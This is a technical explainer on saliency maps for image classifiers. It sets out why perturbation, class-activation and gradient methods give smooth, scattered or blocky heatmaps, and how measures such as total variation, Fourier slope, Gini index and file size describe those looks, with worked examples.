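# Why saliency maps look smooth, scattered or blocky: perturbation, class-activation and gradient methods

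## Saliency maps and the units they are built from

A saliency map is an array of values, one for each location in an image, that measure how much each location mattered to an image classifier's output. People usually view it as a heatmap, alone or on top of the image, with the brightest or warmest colours where the values are highest. The classifier, in this literature nearly always a neural network, assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. Many of the networks that researchers explain this way were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose most common version has 1,000 classes.

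The network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. A final step called the softmax can turn the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. A saliency map is computed for the score of one class, so a photograph that contains both a monkey and a spoon has one map for the monkey and another for the spoon.

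Some methods explain a class's raw score and others its probability, which also depends on the scores of the other classes. Suppose a network has two classes, with a score of 2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". The probability of "dog" is 0.88. If a change to the image lowers the cat score to −2 and leaves the dog score alone, that probability rises to 0.98. The changed pixels therefore affect the probability of "dog" but not its score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the raw score for this reason in a companion technique that generates a typical image of a class. They also used it for their "class saliency maps".

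Sensitivity map, attribution map and pixel attribution map are common synonyms for saliency map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses "saliency map" only for maps of derivatives, while Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* also covers methods that alter parts of the image. The wider sense is more useful for comparing how maps look.

### Smooth, scattered and blocky

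Saliency maps of the same photograph and classifier can look very different. A map is *smooth* when its values change gradually from one location to the next. It is *scattered* when its high values lie on isolated pixels or specks. It is *blocky* when it consists of regions of constant value with abrupt edges.

In *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared maps from several methods for the same two photographs. They called the maps from backpropagation, which carries derivatives backwards through a network from its output to its input, "extremely scattered". They described the maps from LIME and KernelSHAP, which hide parts of the image and estimate each part's effect on the output, as having a "block-like structure". They explained that the blocks appear because both methods hide or keep whole superpixels. A superpixel is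 a connected group of pixels of similar colour, which a segmentation algorithm finds before the explanation starts.

Yi and colleagues' remark about backpropagation is too broad, because they also count Grad-CAM as a backpropagation method, and Grad-CAM produces coarse, soft heatmaps. The scattered maps in their comparison came from the plain pixel gradient and from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that passes the score itself back to the pixels. Using backpropagation therefore doesn't determine how a map looks. Grad-CAM's calculation ends at a coarse grid inside the network, whereas the other two methods' calculations run all the way to the pixels.

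### The unit of each family

A method's *unit* is the smallest part of the image that can receive its own value. Its *native resolution* is the number of separate values the method computes before the map is enlarged to the size of the image.

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, work with three families of methods: perturbation, class activation and gradient. Other writers group the methods differently. Molnar's chapter classes Grad-CAM as a gradient method because its calculation uses gradients. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, in *SWAG*, group it with LIME because both give values to regions rather than single pixels. The three families are useful here because each has its own kind of unit.

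Perturbation methods change part of the image and measure what happens to the score. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of the image to find which parts of a scene mattered for classification. The unit is the region that the method masks as a whole. If a grey square hides 256 pixels and the score falls, the method attributes the fall to the whole square, because a single measurement can't show how much each pixel contributed. The region can be a square patch, a superpixel or a cell of a coarse grid, and the researcher chooses its size. Yi and colleagues' perturbation method used patches of 8×8 pixels and divided each patch's value equally among its pixels. They chose 8 because the maps were easy to understand, but note that the best size differs from image to image.

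Class activation methods, such as Grad-CAM, take their values from inside the network. They apply to convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across a grid. Each channel of a layer produces a grid of activations called a feature map, and these grids are smaller in deeper layers. The unit is one cell of a late feature map. Hartley and colleagues give the size of the final grid as 14×14 for VGG16 and 7×7 for ResNet50, two widely used classifiers. The network's design determines this unit, so the person asking for an explanation doesn't choose it.

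Gradient methods compute the derivative of the score with respect to each input pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The unit is therefore a single pixel, and the map's native resolution equals the image's.

The difference in scale is large. For an image of 224×224 pixels, a common input size, the arithmetic is as follows.

| Unit | Separate values | Pixels per unit |
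|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 50,176 | 1 |
| Cell of a 14×14 feature map | 196 | 256 (16×16) |
| Cell of a 7×7 feature map | 49 | 1,024 (32×32) |
| Superpixel, if there are 50 | 50 | about 1,000 on average |

The number of separate values in a saliency map limits how it can look. A map with 49 separate values cannot contain isolated bright pixels, whatever the classifier does. A map with 50,176 values, one per pixel, can look scattered, but it can also look smooth if neighbouring pixels have similar values.

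The unit also matters for the person who reads the map. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed the term "cognitive chunks" for the basic units of an explanation, and asked what form they take and how many a person can handle. Hartley and colleagues applied the term to saliency maps. They think a cell of a class activation map is so large that it can mislead, and a single pixel is too low-level to explain a decision comprehensibly. They recommend units of a size in between, and begin with 300 superpixels, or about 167 pixels each in an image of this size.

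The chunk and the unit may not be the same thing, though. One of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of a chunk is "chair", meaning a collection of pixels, and a superpixel algorithm that groups by colour may well cut a chair into a dozen pieces. A person looking at an enlarged 7×7 map probably sees one or two blobs rather than 49 cells. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that chunks affected people's performance more than repeated variables did, which gives some support to the general idea that chunks matter. But the chunks in those experiments were newly defined concepts, so the result is little evidence about how big a patch of an image should be.

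### Enlarging a small map

Class activation maps usually look smooth and superpixel maps look blocky, even though a cell of a 7×7 feature map covers almost the same area as one of fifty superpixels. This is partly because superpixels follow the outlines in the photograph. The rest of the difference comes from upsampling, which enlarges a small map to the size of the image.

Take a row with just two values, 0 and 1, and enlarge it fourfold. Nearest-neighbour upsampling copies the closest original value into each new position:

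0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1

Bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring values instead. It treats each original value as sitting at the centre of its own stretch of four positions. Positions between the two centres receive a weighted average, in which the nearer value counts for more, and positions outside the centres keep the end value:

0, 0, 0.125, 0.375, 0.625, 0.875, 1, 1

Both rows contain the same two measurements. The copied row looks blocky because the whole difference between them falls at one edge, while the blended row looks smooth. In two dimensions, the blending runs along both rows and columns. When a 7×7 map is enlarged to 224×224, the centres of neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart, so each one-pixel step along a row changes the value by at most 1/32 of the difference between the cells. Nearest-neighbour copying would turn the same 49 numbers into a grid of flat squares.

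The smoothness of such a map is therefore no evidence that the classifier relies gradually less on the image away from an object. Mucsányi and colleagues call enlarging class activation maps "not theoretically justified". A cell in a late layer typically depends on a much wider area of the image than the patch where the enlarged map places its value. They still consider the maps fairly sound in practice and the worst cases artificial.

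Blending can also happen before the map exists. The perturbation method RISE makes its masks by bilinearly upsampling small binary grids, as Stassin and colleagues describe. It then adds up the masks with weights that depend on the score. Because the masks have soft edges, their sum does too. Superpixel methods normally skip blending and give every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so the edges stay hard.

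### Display choices

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that converting a map's finished values into colours is "surprisingly nuanced" and has a large effect on the impression the map makes. Most of their examples are gradient maps, where these choices matter most.

The first choice is how to show the sign of each derivative, which is negative where brightening the pixel lowers the score. A map can show positive and negative values in different colours, drop the negative values, or show absolute values. If a row of derivatives runs 1, −1, 1, −1, a two-colour map changes colour at every pixel. Dropping the negative values gives 1, 0, 1, 0, which is still speckled, but taking absolute values gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which is uniform. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer for ImageNet photographs, possibly because the sign depends on context. A dark ball on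 a bright background gives negative derivatives, while a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are always white, they regard the positive values as the meaningful signal.

A colour image also has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so each pixel has three derivatives, but the map needs one value. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three magnitudes. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the SmoothGrad version as a sum of the magnitudes. A pixel with derivatives 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 is as bright as one with 0.3, 0 and 0 under the first rule, but twice as bright under the second (0.6 against 0.3).

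Extreme values cause a more visible problem, because gradient maps usually contain a few pixels with far higher values than the rest. If one pixel has the value 100 and most of the others are near 1, scaling brightness to the maximum shows most of the map at about 1% of full brightness. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile and warn that without this step a map may look almost entirely black. In a 224×224 image, the cap puts about 500 pixels at full brightness and lets the rest use the whole range. The same values can therefore look like a few isolated specks without the cap and a dense, grainy texture with it.

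Some methods multiply the map by the image. The product tends to look simpler and sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that the sharpness may come from the image, since a black-and-white edge there can leave an edge in the product where the map had none. If black has the value zero, the product is zero everywhere on a black ball, whatever the map shows there. A colour scale with only a few steps also makes a smooth map look somewhat blocky, because it turns a gradual slope into bands with visible borders.

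Authors may smooth a map just to make it easier to see. Yi and colleagues averaged the gradient maps in their comparison over a flat window 8 pixels wide because of the maps' "low visibility". Their printed examples of scatter were therefore less scattered than the raw derivatives.

### Where learning enters

A *learned component* is any part of the procedure that optimisation sets. There is always at least one, the classifier's trained weights, and changing these can change how a map looks even when the method stays the same. Smilkov and colleagues added random noise to the training images of two classifiers, one for MNIST and one for ImageNet, and found that the resulting networks' gradient maps looked less noisy. They judged this by eye, but they used the same formula for every map, so the difference had to come from the weights.

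Other methods run a new fit for each image. Meaningful Perturbations, which Mucsányi and colleagues describe, fits a mask, an array of values between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each location stays unblurred. An optimiser adjusts the mask so that blurring a small area lowers the class score as much as possible. The finished mask is the saliency map, and its appearance depends on the optimiser's objective as well as on the classifier.

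An explainer network is trained in advance on many images and then produces a map for a new one in a single pass. Learning to Explain (L2X), an early related method, trains a selector network to pick out the parts of an input that carry the most information about the classifier's output. Yi and colleagues note that MNIST is the only image dataset on which L2X was demonstrated. Patterns that an explainer network learns from its training images can affect the map it produces for a new image.

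## Measuring how smooth, scattered or blocky a map is

Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that training with noise gave cleaner gradient maps. A numerical measure would let researchers make the same comparison over thousands of images. But no single number covers smooth, scattered and blocky, and some common measures of a map's "complexity" don't depend on where the bright pixels are.

Three rows of values are enough to show how the measures differ. Each row has eight values, a maximum of 1 and a sum of 4.

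| Row | Values | Total variation | Squared variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Scattered | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Ramp | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2 | 0.67 |

### Differences between neighbours

Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values. The blocky row jumps from 0 to 1 once and back once, which gives 2. The scattered row changes by 1 at each of its seven steps, which gives 7. The smooth row rises and falls in six steps of 1/3, which also gives 2. Any row that rises once from 0 to 1 and falls back once has a total variation of 2, however gradual the changes. Total variation therefore separates the scattered row from the other two, but doesn't distinguish the blocky row from the smooth one.

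The squared form squares each difference before adding. A step of 1/3 counts for only 1/9, so the ramp's six steps add up to 0.67, while the jumps of 1 in the other rows count as much as before. All three rows now have different totals. Dividing the squared form by the plain form gives a typical jump size, which is 1 for the block and 1/3 for the ramp. A map with low total variation is blocky if its jumps are large and smooth if they are small.

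For a two-dimensional map m, total variation adds the vertical and the horizontal differences:

TV(m) = Σ |m(i+1, j) − m(i, j)| + Σ |m(i, j+1) − m(i, j)|

If the map contains only 0s and 1s, total variation is the length of the border between bright and dark, measured in pixel edges. A bright 4×4 square in the middle of a dark map has a total variation of 16, but the same 16 pixels have a total variation of 64 if they are spread out so that none touch.

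Doubling every value in a map doubles the plain form of total variation and quadruples the squared form, so maps need a common scale before they can be compared. The choice of scale also affects the comparison. A row with a single bright pixel of value 1 has a total variation of 2, the same as the block. Brightening that pixel until the row sums to 4, like the others, raises its total variation to 8.

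Upsampling also affects the result. Enlarging a row of two values, 0 and 1, fourfold gives a total variation of 1 whether the method copies the values or blends them. The squared variation is 1 for the copied row and 0.22 for the blended one, so it partly reflects how the map was enlarged.

### The spectrum of a map

A Fourier transform rewrites a map as a sum of waves, each with its own spatial frequency, and gives the strength, or amplitude, of each wave. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, used this to compare families of methods. Their procedure has four steps:

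1. Transform each map and keep the amplitudes. They form a grid with the zero frequency at its centre. Distance from the centre is the frequency of a wave, and the angle is its direction.
2. Average these grids over 1,000 images.
3. Average the amplitudes around each circle about the centre. This gives a single curve of amplitude against frequency, the *Fourier signature*.
4. Fit a straight line to the curve. Its slope is the *power/frequency slope*.

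A row of values has no directions to average over, so the three example rows need only the transform and the line. Their amplitudes are:

| Cycles per row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 4 | 2.61 | 0 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Scattered | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Ramp | 4 | 2.10 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

The amplitude at zero cycles is the sum of the row. All the variation in the scattered row is at four cycles, the highest frequency that eight values can represent. The block and the ramp vary mainly at one cycle, but the block has seven times the ramp's amplitude at three cycles, because a hard edge contains high frequencies as well as low ones.

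A line through all five amplitudes has a slope of 0 for the scattered row, −0.95 for the block and −1.00 for the ramp. A slope near zero thus indicates more high-frequency power than a steeply negative one. The slope is much less useful for telling blocky maps from smooth ones. If the line starts at one cycle instead of zero, the block's slope (−0.68) is steeper than the ramp's (−0.62).

Muzellec and colleagues found that methods using the gradient with respect to the input pixels had more high-frequency power than perturbation methods, with Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ in between. Their main results are for a ResNet50 classifier, but they report consistent results for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and for a vision transformer, which has no convolutional feature maps for Grad-CAM to use. They trace the extra high-frequency power to the gradients themselves.

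The paper confusingly says that the gradient methods have a "lower" slope than the perturbation methods. By its definition, more high-frequency power puts the slope closer to zero, which is higher if the slopes are negative. "Lower" makes sense there only if it means "less steep", but a caption in the appendix uses the same word for less high-frequency power. The curves and the definition agree, so it seems safest to rely on both.

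A map with little high-frequency power is not necessarily smooth. A map made of a few large patches has much less high-frequency power than a map of specks, but it still has hard edges. The perturbation methods in this comparison produce both hard-edged maps (occlusion, which covers one patch at a time) and soft-edged ones (RISE).

The signature also leaves out position. A map with one bright pixel on an empty background has equal amplitude at every frequency. A map filled with random noise does too, on average, so both have a slope of about zero despite looking different.

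When Muzellec and colleagues compared gradients at different depths of a network, they warned that slopes from maps of different sizes aren't comparable, because the signatures have different lengths. A 7×7 map must be enlarged before its slope can be compared with a pixel map's, and the slope then partly reflects the interpolation.

### Expected Frequency

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, summarise the same kind of spectrum by its average frequency rather than by a slope. They define *Expected Frequency* as

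EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

Here ω is the frequency and S(ω) is the power (squared amplitude) at that frequency, averaged around circles as before. They scale S so that it sums to 1, so EF is the mean frequency weighted by power. A lower EF means a smoother map.

The block has a power of 6.83 at one cycle and 1.17 at three. Leaving out the zero frequency, its mean frequency is (1 × 6.83 + 3 × 1.17) / 8, or 1.29. The ramp's is 1.01 and the scattered row's is 4. As expected, EF is lowest for the smooth row and highest for the scattered one, but the smooth and blocky rows are much closer to each other than either is to the scattered row.

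Before the transform, Mehrpanah and colleagues replace each pixel's value by its rank, expressed as the share of pixels with an equal or lower value. This stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the spectrum, and it reflects their view that the order of the values is often more informative than their size. It also magnifies differences that nobody would notice in a heatmap. Take this row:

0, 0.01, 0, 0.01, 9, 9, 9, 9

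On an ordinary colour scale it looks like a dark half and a bright half. After ranking it becomes

0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1

and the invisible flicker on the left now covers a third of the range. Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is very sensitive to small variations, and average over 1,000 images to reduce the effect. Averaging makes the result steadier, but it won't remove faint grain that is present in every map.

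For a small convolutional network, Mehrpanah and colleagues report an EF, multiplied by 10,000, of 0.390 for the plain gradient, 0.286 for SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and 0.293 for Grad-CAM. The near tie between SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM is surprising, given how different their units are. The ranking may be part of the reason, or the small network's last feature map may be fairly fine. On a ResNet50, where that map is a 7×7 grid, the two methods are much further apart: SmoothGrad differs from the plain gradient's 0.263 by 0.017, and Grad-CAM differs from it by 0.130. Mehrpanah and colleagues also use these differences to measure faithfulness, which is separate from how a map looks.

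### Sparsity and entropy

Variation and frequency both depend on how the values are arranged. Sparsity depends only on which values there are. A map is sparse when a few locations hold most of the total, and the usual measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applies it to the absolute values of a map. For n such values v, it can be written as

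G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |vᵢ − vⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ vᵢ)

The Gini index is 0 when all pixels have equal values and close to 1 when one pixel has all the saliency. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out its resemblance to total variation. Both add up absolute differences between pixel values, but total variation compares only neighbouring pixels, while the Gini index compares every pair.

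The Gini index therefore can't tell scattered from blocky. The block and the scattered row each have four 1s and four 0s, so both have an index of 0.5. The ramp has 0.42. Muzellec and colleagues in effect made a two-dimensional version of this example while testing other measures. They placed a soft blob at random in an empty map, then moved its pixels to random positions. The blob and the resulting specks have the same Gini index.

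In *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining why a classifier chose one class over another, gradient methods generally had higher Gini indices than occlusion and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a baseline image. This fits the observation that gradient maps contain a few extreme values, but it isn't evidence that those values are far apart in the image.

A sparser map can be misleading, though people often take sparsity as a sign that a map is easy to read. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025), for example, describes sparser maps as more comprehensible and "human-friendly". *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of aerial and satellite images, gives a counterexample. In a picture that is nearly all forest, an occlusion map highlights the whole forest evenly and has a sparsity score of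 0.08, while a map from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) picks out one small area and has a score of 0.47. The LRP map is misleading because the evidence for "forest" is spread over the entire picture. Sparsity is a more reasonable goal for photographs of single objects.

Entropy has a similar weakness. The usual version divides each absolute value by the total, giving shares p that add up to 1, and computes −Σ p ln p, which is highest when all the shares are equal. The block and the scattered row both have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39, and the ramp has 1.70, so the smooth row counts as the most complex of the three. This ranking clearly doesn't match how people think of complexity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cautions that such a mismatch is possible, although the definition is convenient to compute.

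Another version of entropy uses how often each brightness value occurs, which also ignores position. *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning* (2021), which studies Grad-CAM maps, therefore favours "spatial disorder entropy", based on pairs of pixels at each distance from one another. This takes account of arrangement, but it measures unpredictability, so perfectly regular alternation scores low even though it looks like specks. The seven neighbouring pairs in the scattered row are all either 1-0 or 0-1, whereas the block also contains 0-0 and 1-1. The entropy of those pairs is 0.99 bits for the scattered row and 1.84 for the block.

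### Compressed file size

A simple alternative is to save the heatmap as an image and check the file size. Compression exploits repetition and predictable patterns, so random specks take more space than large even areas. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) used file size as a secondary measure of heatmap quality because they held that a good heatmap should be as sparse and non-random as possible.

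They compared gradient maps, maps from LRP, and maps from deconvolution, a technique that projects a network's activity back to the pixels. These are the average sizes for ImageNet photographs:

| Method | PNG | JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 177 KB | 22 KB |
| Deconvolution | 164 KB | 18 KB |
| LRP | 154 KB | 13 KB |

The order was the same on two collections of scene photographs, and it matched Samek and colleagues' impression that the LRP maps were the least noisy. But all three methods work at the pixel level, so the result doesn't show how file size would rank a superpixel map against a class activation map.

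The size of the difference depends heavily on the file format. The LRP files are 13% smaller than the gradient files as PNGs and 41% smaller as JPEGs. PNG keeps every pixel exactly and compresses large areas of identical colour well. JPEG stores small squares of the image as sums of waves and drops much of the fine detail, so gradual changes take up little space and hard edges take up more. Judged by file size, a blocky map could well be simpler than a smooth one in PNG and more complex in JPEG.

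Compressed file size can even depend on the image's orientation, because many lossless methods encode pixels in a fixed order and predict each one from those before it. *Reflections on Shannon Information* (2016) notes that rotating an image by 90 or 180 degrees before compression can change the file size considerably, although rotating a saliency map doesn't make it look more or less scattered.

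## Masking fixed regions: patches, superpixels and random grids

In a perturbation method, the researcher chooses the regions to mask. Smaller regions can give a more detailed map, but they require more runs of the classifier, and masking each one changes the score less, which makes its effect harder to separate from noise. This limit applies to occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE. The four methods differ in the shape of their regions and in how they combine the scores, and these two choices explain most of the difference in how their maps look.

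None of these methods needs access to the classifier's internals. They set their masks in advance or draw them at random, whereas other methods search for the best mask by optimisation.

### Occlusion

Occlusion slides a square across the image and runs the classifier once at each position. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a grey square and plotted the probability of the correct class against its position, so important places have low values in their maps. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of that breed fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

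Other versions record the fall in the score, so that important places have high values. For an image x, a score f and a square at position a:

drop(a) = f(x) − f(x with the square at a)

A 32-pixel square that moves 32 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image has 7 positions along each side and 49 in all. The positions don't overlap, so each pixel belongs to exactly one square and is assigned the drop in score from masking that square. The map therefore consists of 49 flat squares with hard edges.

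If the square moves only 8 pixels at a time, it has (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions along each side, or 625 in all. A pixel away from the border now lies under 16 different squares, four across and four down, and a simple way to combine their drops is to average them. To see the effect, consider one row of positions, and suppose that all the evidence lies in a single stretch 8 pixels long. Any square that covers this stretch lowers the score by 0.8, and other squares have no effect. The averages for successive 8-pixel stretches are:

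0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0

The evidence is in the middle stretch, where all four overlapping squares produce the drop. One stretch away, only three of the four squares reach the evidence, and the number falls by one with each further stretch. The map now rises and falls in small steps and peaks in the right place, but its highlight is 56 pixels wide, compared with 32 for the blocky map and 8 for the evidence. Overlapping squares locate the peak more precisely without making the unit any smaller. The slope comes entirely from the averaging, since the classifier in this example doesn't rely on the surrounding pixels.

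The pseudo-code for occlusion in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) sums the relative drops from all the masks covering a pixel instead of averaging them, then divides the whole map by its sum. With the 625 squares above, a corner pixel lies under one square and a central pixel under 16. Equal drops would therefore make the corner one-sixteenth as bright as the centre, and the map would fade towards its borders regardless of the classifier.

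The occlusion maps in *Grad-CAM* (2016) store each drop at a single location instead of spreading it over the square. In the one-row example, this gives a plateau of four neighbouring values of 0.8 with zeros on both sides, rather than a slope. In an appendix, *Grad-CAM* compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on one photograph and judges 35 pixels a good compromise between sharp detail and a smooth appearance. Larger squares look smoother because neighbouring positions hide nearly the same pixels. When a 90-pixel square moves one pixel sideways, 89 of the 90 columns it hid stay hidden, compared with 9 of 10 for a 10-pixel square.

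The fill used for the square also affects the map. Yi and colleagues point out that a classifier treats grey pixels as evidence of something grey, rather than as missing information. Random values can also cause problems. For their photograph of a ptarmigan, a network gave the correct class a probability of 0.44. Replacing part of the bird with random values lowered this to 0.19, but replacing part of the background lowered it further, to 0.16. They attribute this to a mismatch between the altered image and the photographs used to train the network. Bright patches in the background of an occlusion map may therefore be caused by the fill. When they filled the gaps with plausible content from a trained network, changes to the background had little effect.

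### Drawing the superpixels

LIME and KernelSHAP usually mask superpixels, so a segmentation algorithm has to run first. A common choice is SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), which takes an image of N pixels, a desired number of superpixels k and a compactness setting m. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm in detail.

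1. Place k centres on a regular grid, S = √(N/k) pixels apart. Move each centre to the point in its 3×3 neighbourhood where colour changes least, so that it doesn't start on an edge.
2. Assign each pixel to the closest centre, searching only nearby centres.
3. Move each centre to the average position and colour of its pixels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres barely move, then attach any stray fragments to a neighbouring superpixel.

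"Closest" combines colour and position:

D = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)² m²)

Here d_c is the difference in colour and d_s is the distance in pixels. With 49 superpixels on a 224×224 image, S is 32, so SLIC starts from the same 7×7 grid as the non-overlapping occlusion squares. The setting m determines how far the regions can depart from that grid.

For example, a pixel might lie 10 pixels from centre A and 22 from centre B, with a colour that differs from A's by 20 and from B's by 2. If m is 10, its SLIC distances are 20.2 to A and 7.2 to B, so it joins B, which is closer in colour. If m is 40, they are 23.6 and 27.6, so it joins A, which is closer in position. A low m therefore produces irregular regions that follow colour edges, while a high m keeps regions compact. In a plain area, position decides almost everything because the colour differences are close to zero. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel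 Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) shows SLIC dividing the plain water around a ship into a grid for this reason.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

Hiding one region at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the class "dog", hiding one hardly changes the score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which instead hides random combinations of superpixels. A list z of d zeros and ones describes each combination, where d is the number of superpixels, 1 means "kept" and 0 means "greyed out". The method has four steps.

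1. Draw many random lists z, build the masked images and record the scores f(z).
2. Give each masked image a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
3. Fit a linear model g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d by making Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.
4. Paint each coefficient w_j over all the pixels of superpixel j.

Ribeiro and colleagues' own formula has no constant w₀, but including it makes the comparison with KernelSHAP easier. They also limit the explanation to K superpixels, with K set to 10 in their example with Google's Inception network. They select these superpixels with a lasso regression, which pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the remaining coefficients by ordinary least squares.

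KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear model with different weights, as *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) explains. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the weight of a masked image that keeps |z| of the d superpixels as

π(z) = (d − 1) / (C(d, |z|) · |z| · (d − |z|))

where C(d, |z|) is the number of ways to choose |z| superpixels out of d. This weight is infinite for the fully masked and the unmasked image, so the model has to match both scores exactly. With these weights and all possible masks, the coefficients equal the Shapley values. A region's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the regions could be added to the image.

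In the two-dog example, the score is 0.9 if at least one dog is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Each dog occupies one superpixel. The LIME weights below are 1 for the full image, 0.25 for each image with one dog missing and 0.0625 for the image with both missing.

| Method | Left dog | Right dog |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding one dog at a time | 0 | 0 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.40 | 0.40 |

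The methods assign the dogs very different importance, but their maps all have the same outlines. Step 4 allows no variation within a superpixel, so any edge in the map is a border that the segmentation algorithm drew before the classifier processed any masked images. The regression can hide a border by giving two neighbouring superpixels equal coefficients, but it cannot move or add one.

A LIME map that follows a dog's ears therefore shows that the colour changes at the ears, not that the classifier uses their shape. With the same segmentation, a different classifier's map would have the same possible outlines in different shades. If an ear and a patch of brown wall end up in one superpixel, more masks won't separate them. Some evidence isn't tied to a particular region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which the presence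 or absence of superpixels can't explain.

Sampling error is also hard to see in a superpixel map. Fifty superpixels have about 10¹⁵ combinations, and in practice the methods sample a few hundred or a few thousand of them. Too few samples give whole regions the wrong shade, but the regions stay flat and crisp. Comparing two runs with different random masks is a useful check.

### Changing the segmentation

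Schallner and colleagues tested how much the segmentation matters, using a ResNet50 that detects malaria in images of blood cells. For 85 infected cells that the network classified correctly, they compared LIME's most important superpixel with the relevant area that people had marked by hand. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the area two regions share by the total area they cover, so 1 means a perfect match.

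| Segmentation algorithm | Mean Jaccard coefficient |
|---|---|
| Quick-Shift, LIME's default | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quick-Shift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

The classifier was the same throughout, so the large differences come from the segmentation. Tuning the settings alone raised Quick-Shift from 0.52 to 0.89. The ranking is weaker evidence about which algorithm explains the classifier best, because Schallner and colleagues tuned the algorithms to maximise this same coefficient, which measures agreement with a region drawn by a person. Values close to 1 are also surprisingly high for such a region, and may partly reflect agreement about the empty background. Malaria parasites are small, compact targets, and Schallner and colleagues expect Compact-Watershed, which produces small, even superpixels, to do worse on large, irregular features.

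Boubekki and colleagues use the classifier itself to draw the regions. They enlarge feature maps from several layers to a common size, so that each pixel has a list of activations, and then group pixels with similar lists. Segments from shallow layers follow strong edges in the photograph, while those from deeper layers are simpler and correspond less closely to colour. They use the segments to average existing saliency maps rather than as masks, but the choice of regions raises the same problem in both cases.

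One of their examples is a photograph of a car with a person in front of it. The classifier had learned ten classes, none of which was "person", but SLIC and Felzenszwalb's algorithm still followed the edges and isolated parts of the person. The new method, using the deeper layers of a ResNet18, gave the person a separate region when it formed ten groups but not when it formed five. The new method's borders therefore carry some information about the classifier, but they aren't very stable, because the clustering starts from random positions and its result can change from run to run. The method also produced many artefacts with a vision transformer.

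### RISE

RISE avoids segmentation altogether. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the value of a pixel λ as the average score over random masks that keep it:

S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1]

Here I is the image, M is a mask, and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel, so a mask value of 0 turns a pixel black. The experiments with 224×224 images used the following procedure.

1. Draw a 7×7 grid of zeros and ones, each equally likely.
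2. Enlarge the grid to 256×256 pixels by bilinear interpolation. Its values now vary gradually between 0 and 1, and each cell is about 37 pixels wide.
3. Cut out a 224×224 window at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction.
4. Multiply the image by this mask and record the score.
5. Repeat for N masks and combine them:

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (E[M] · N)) Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ)

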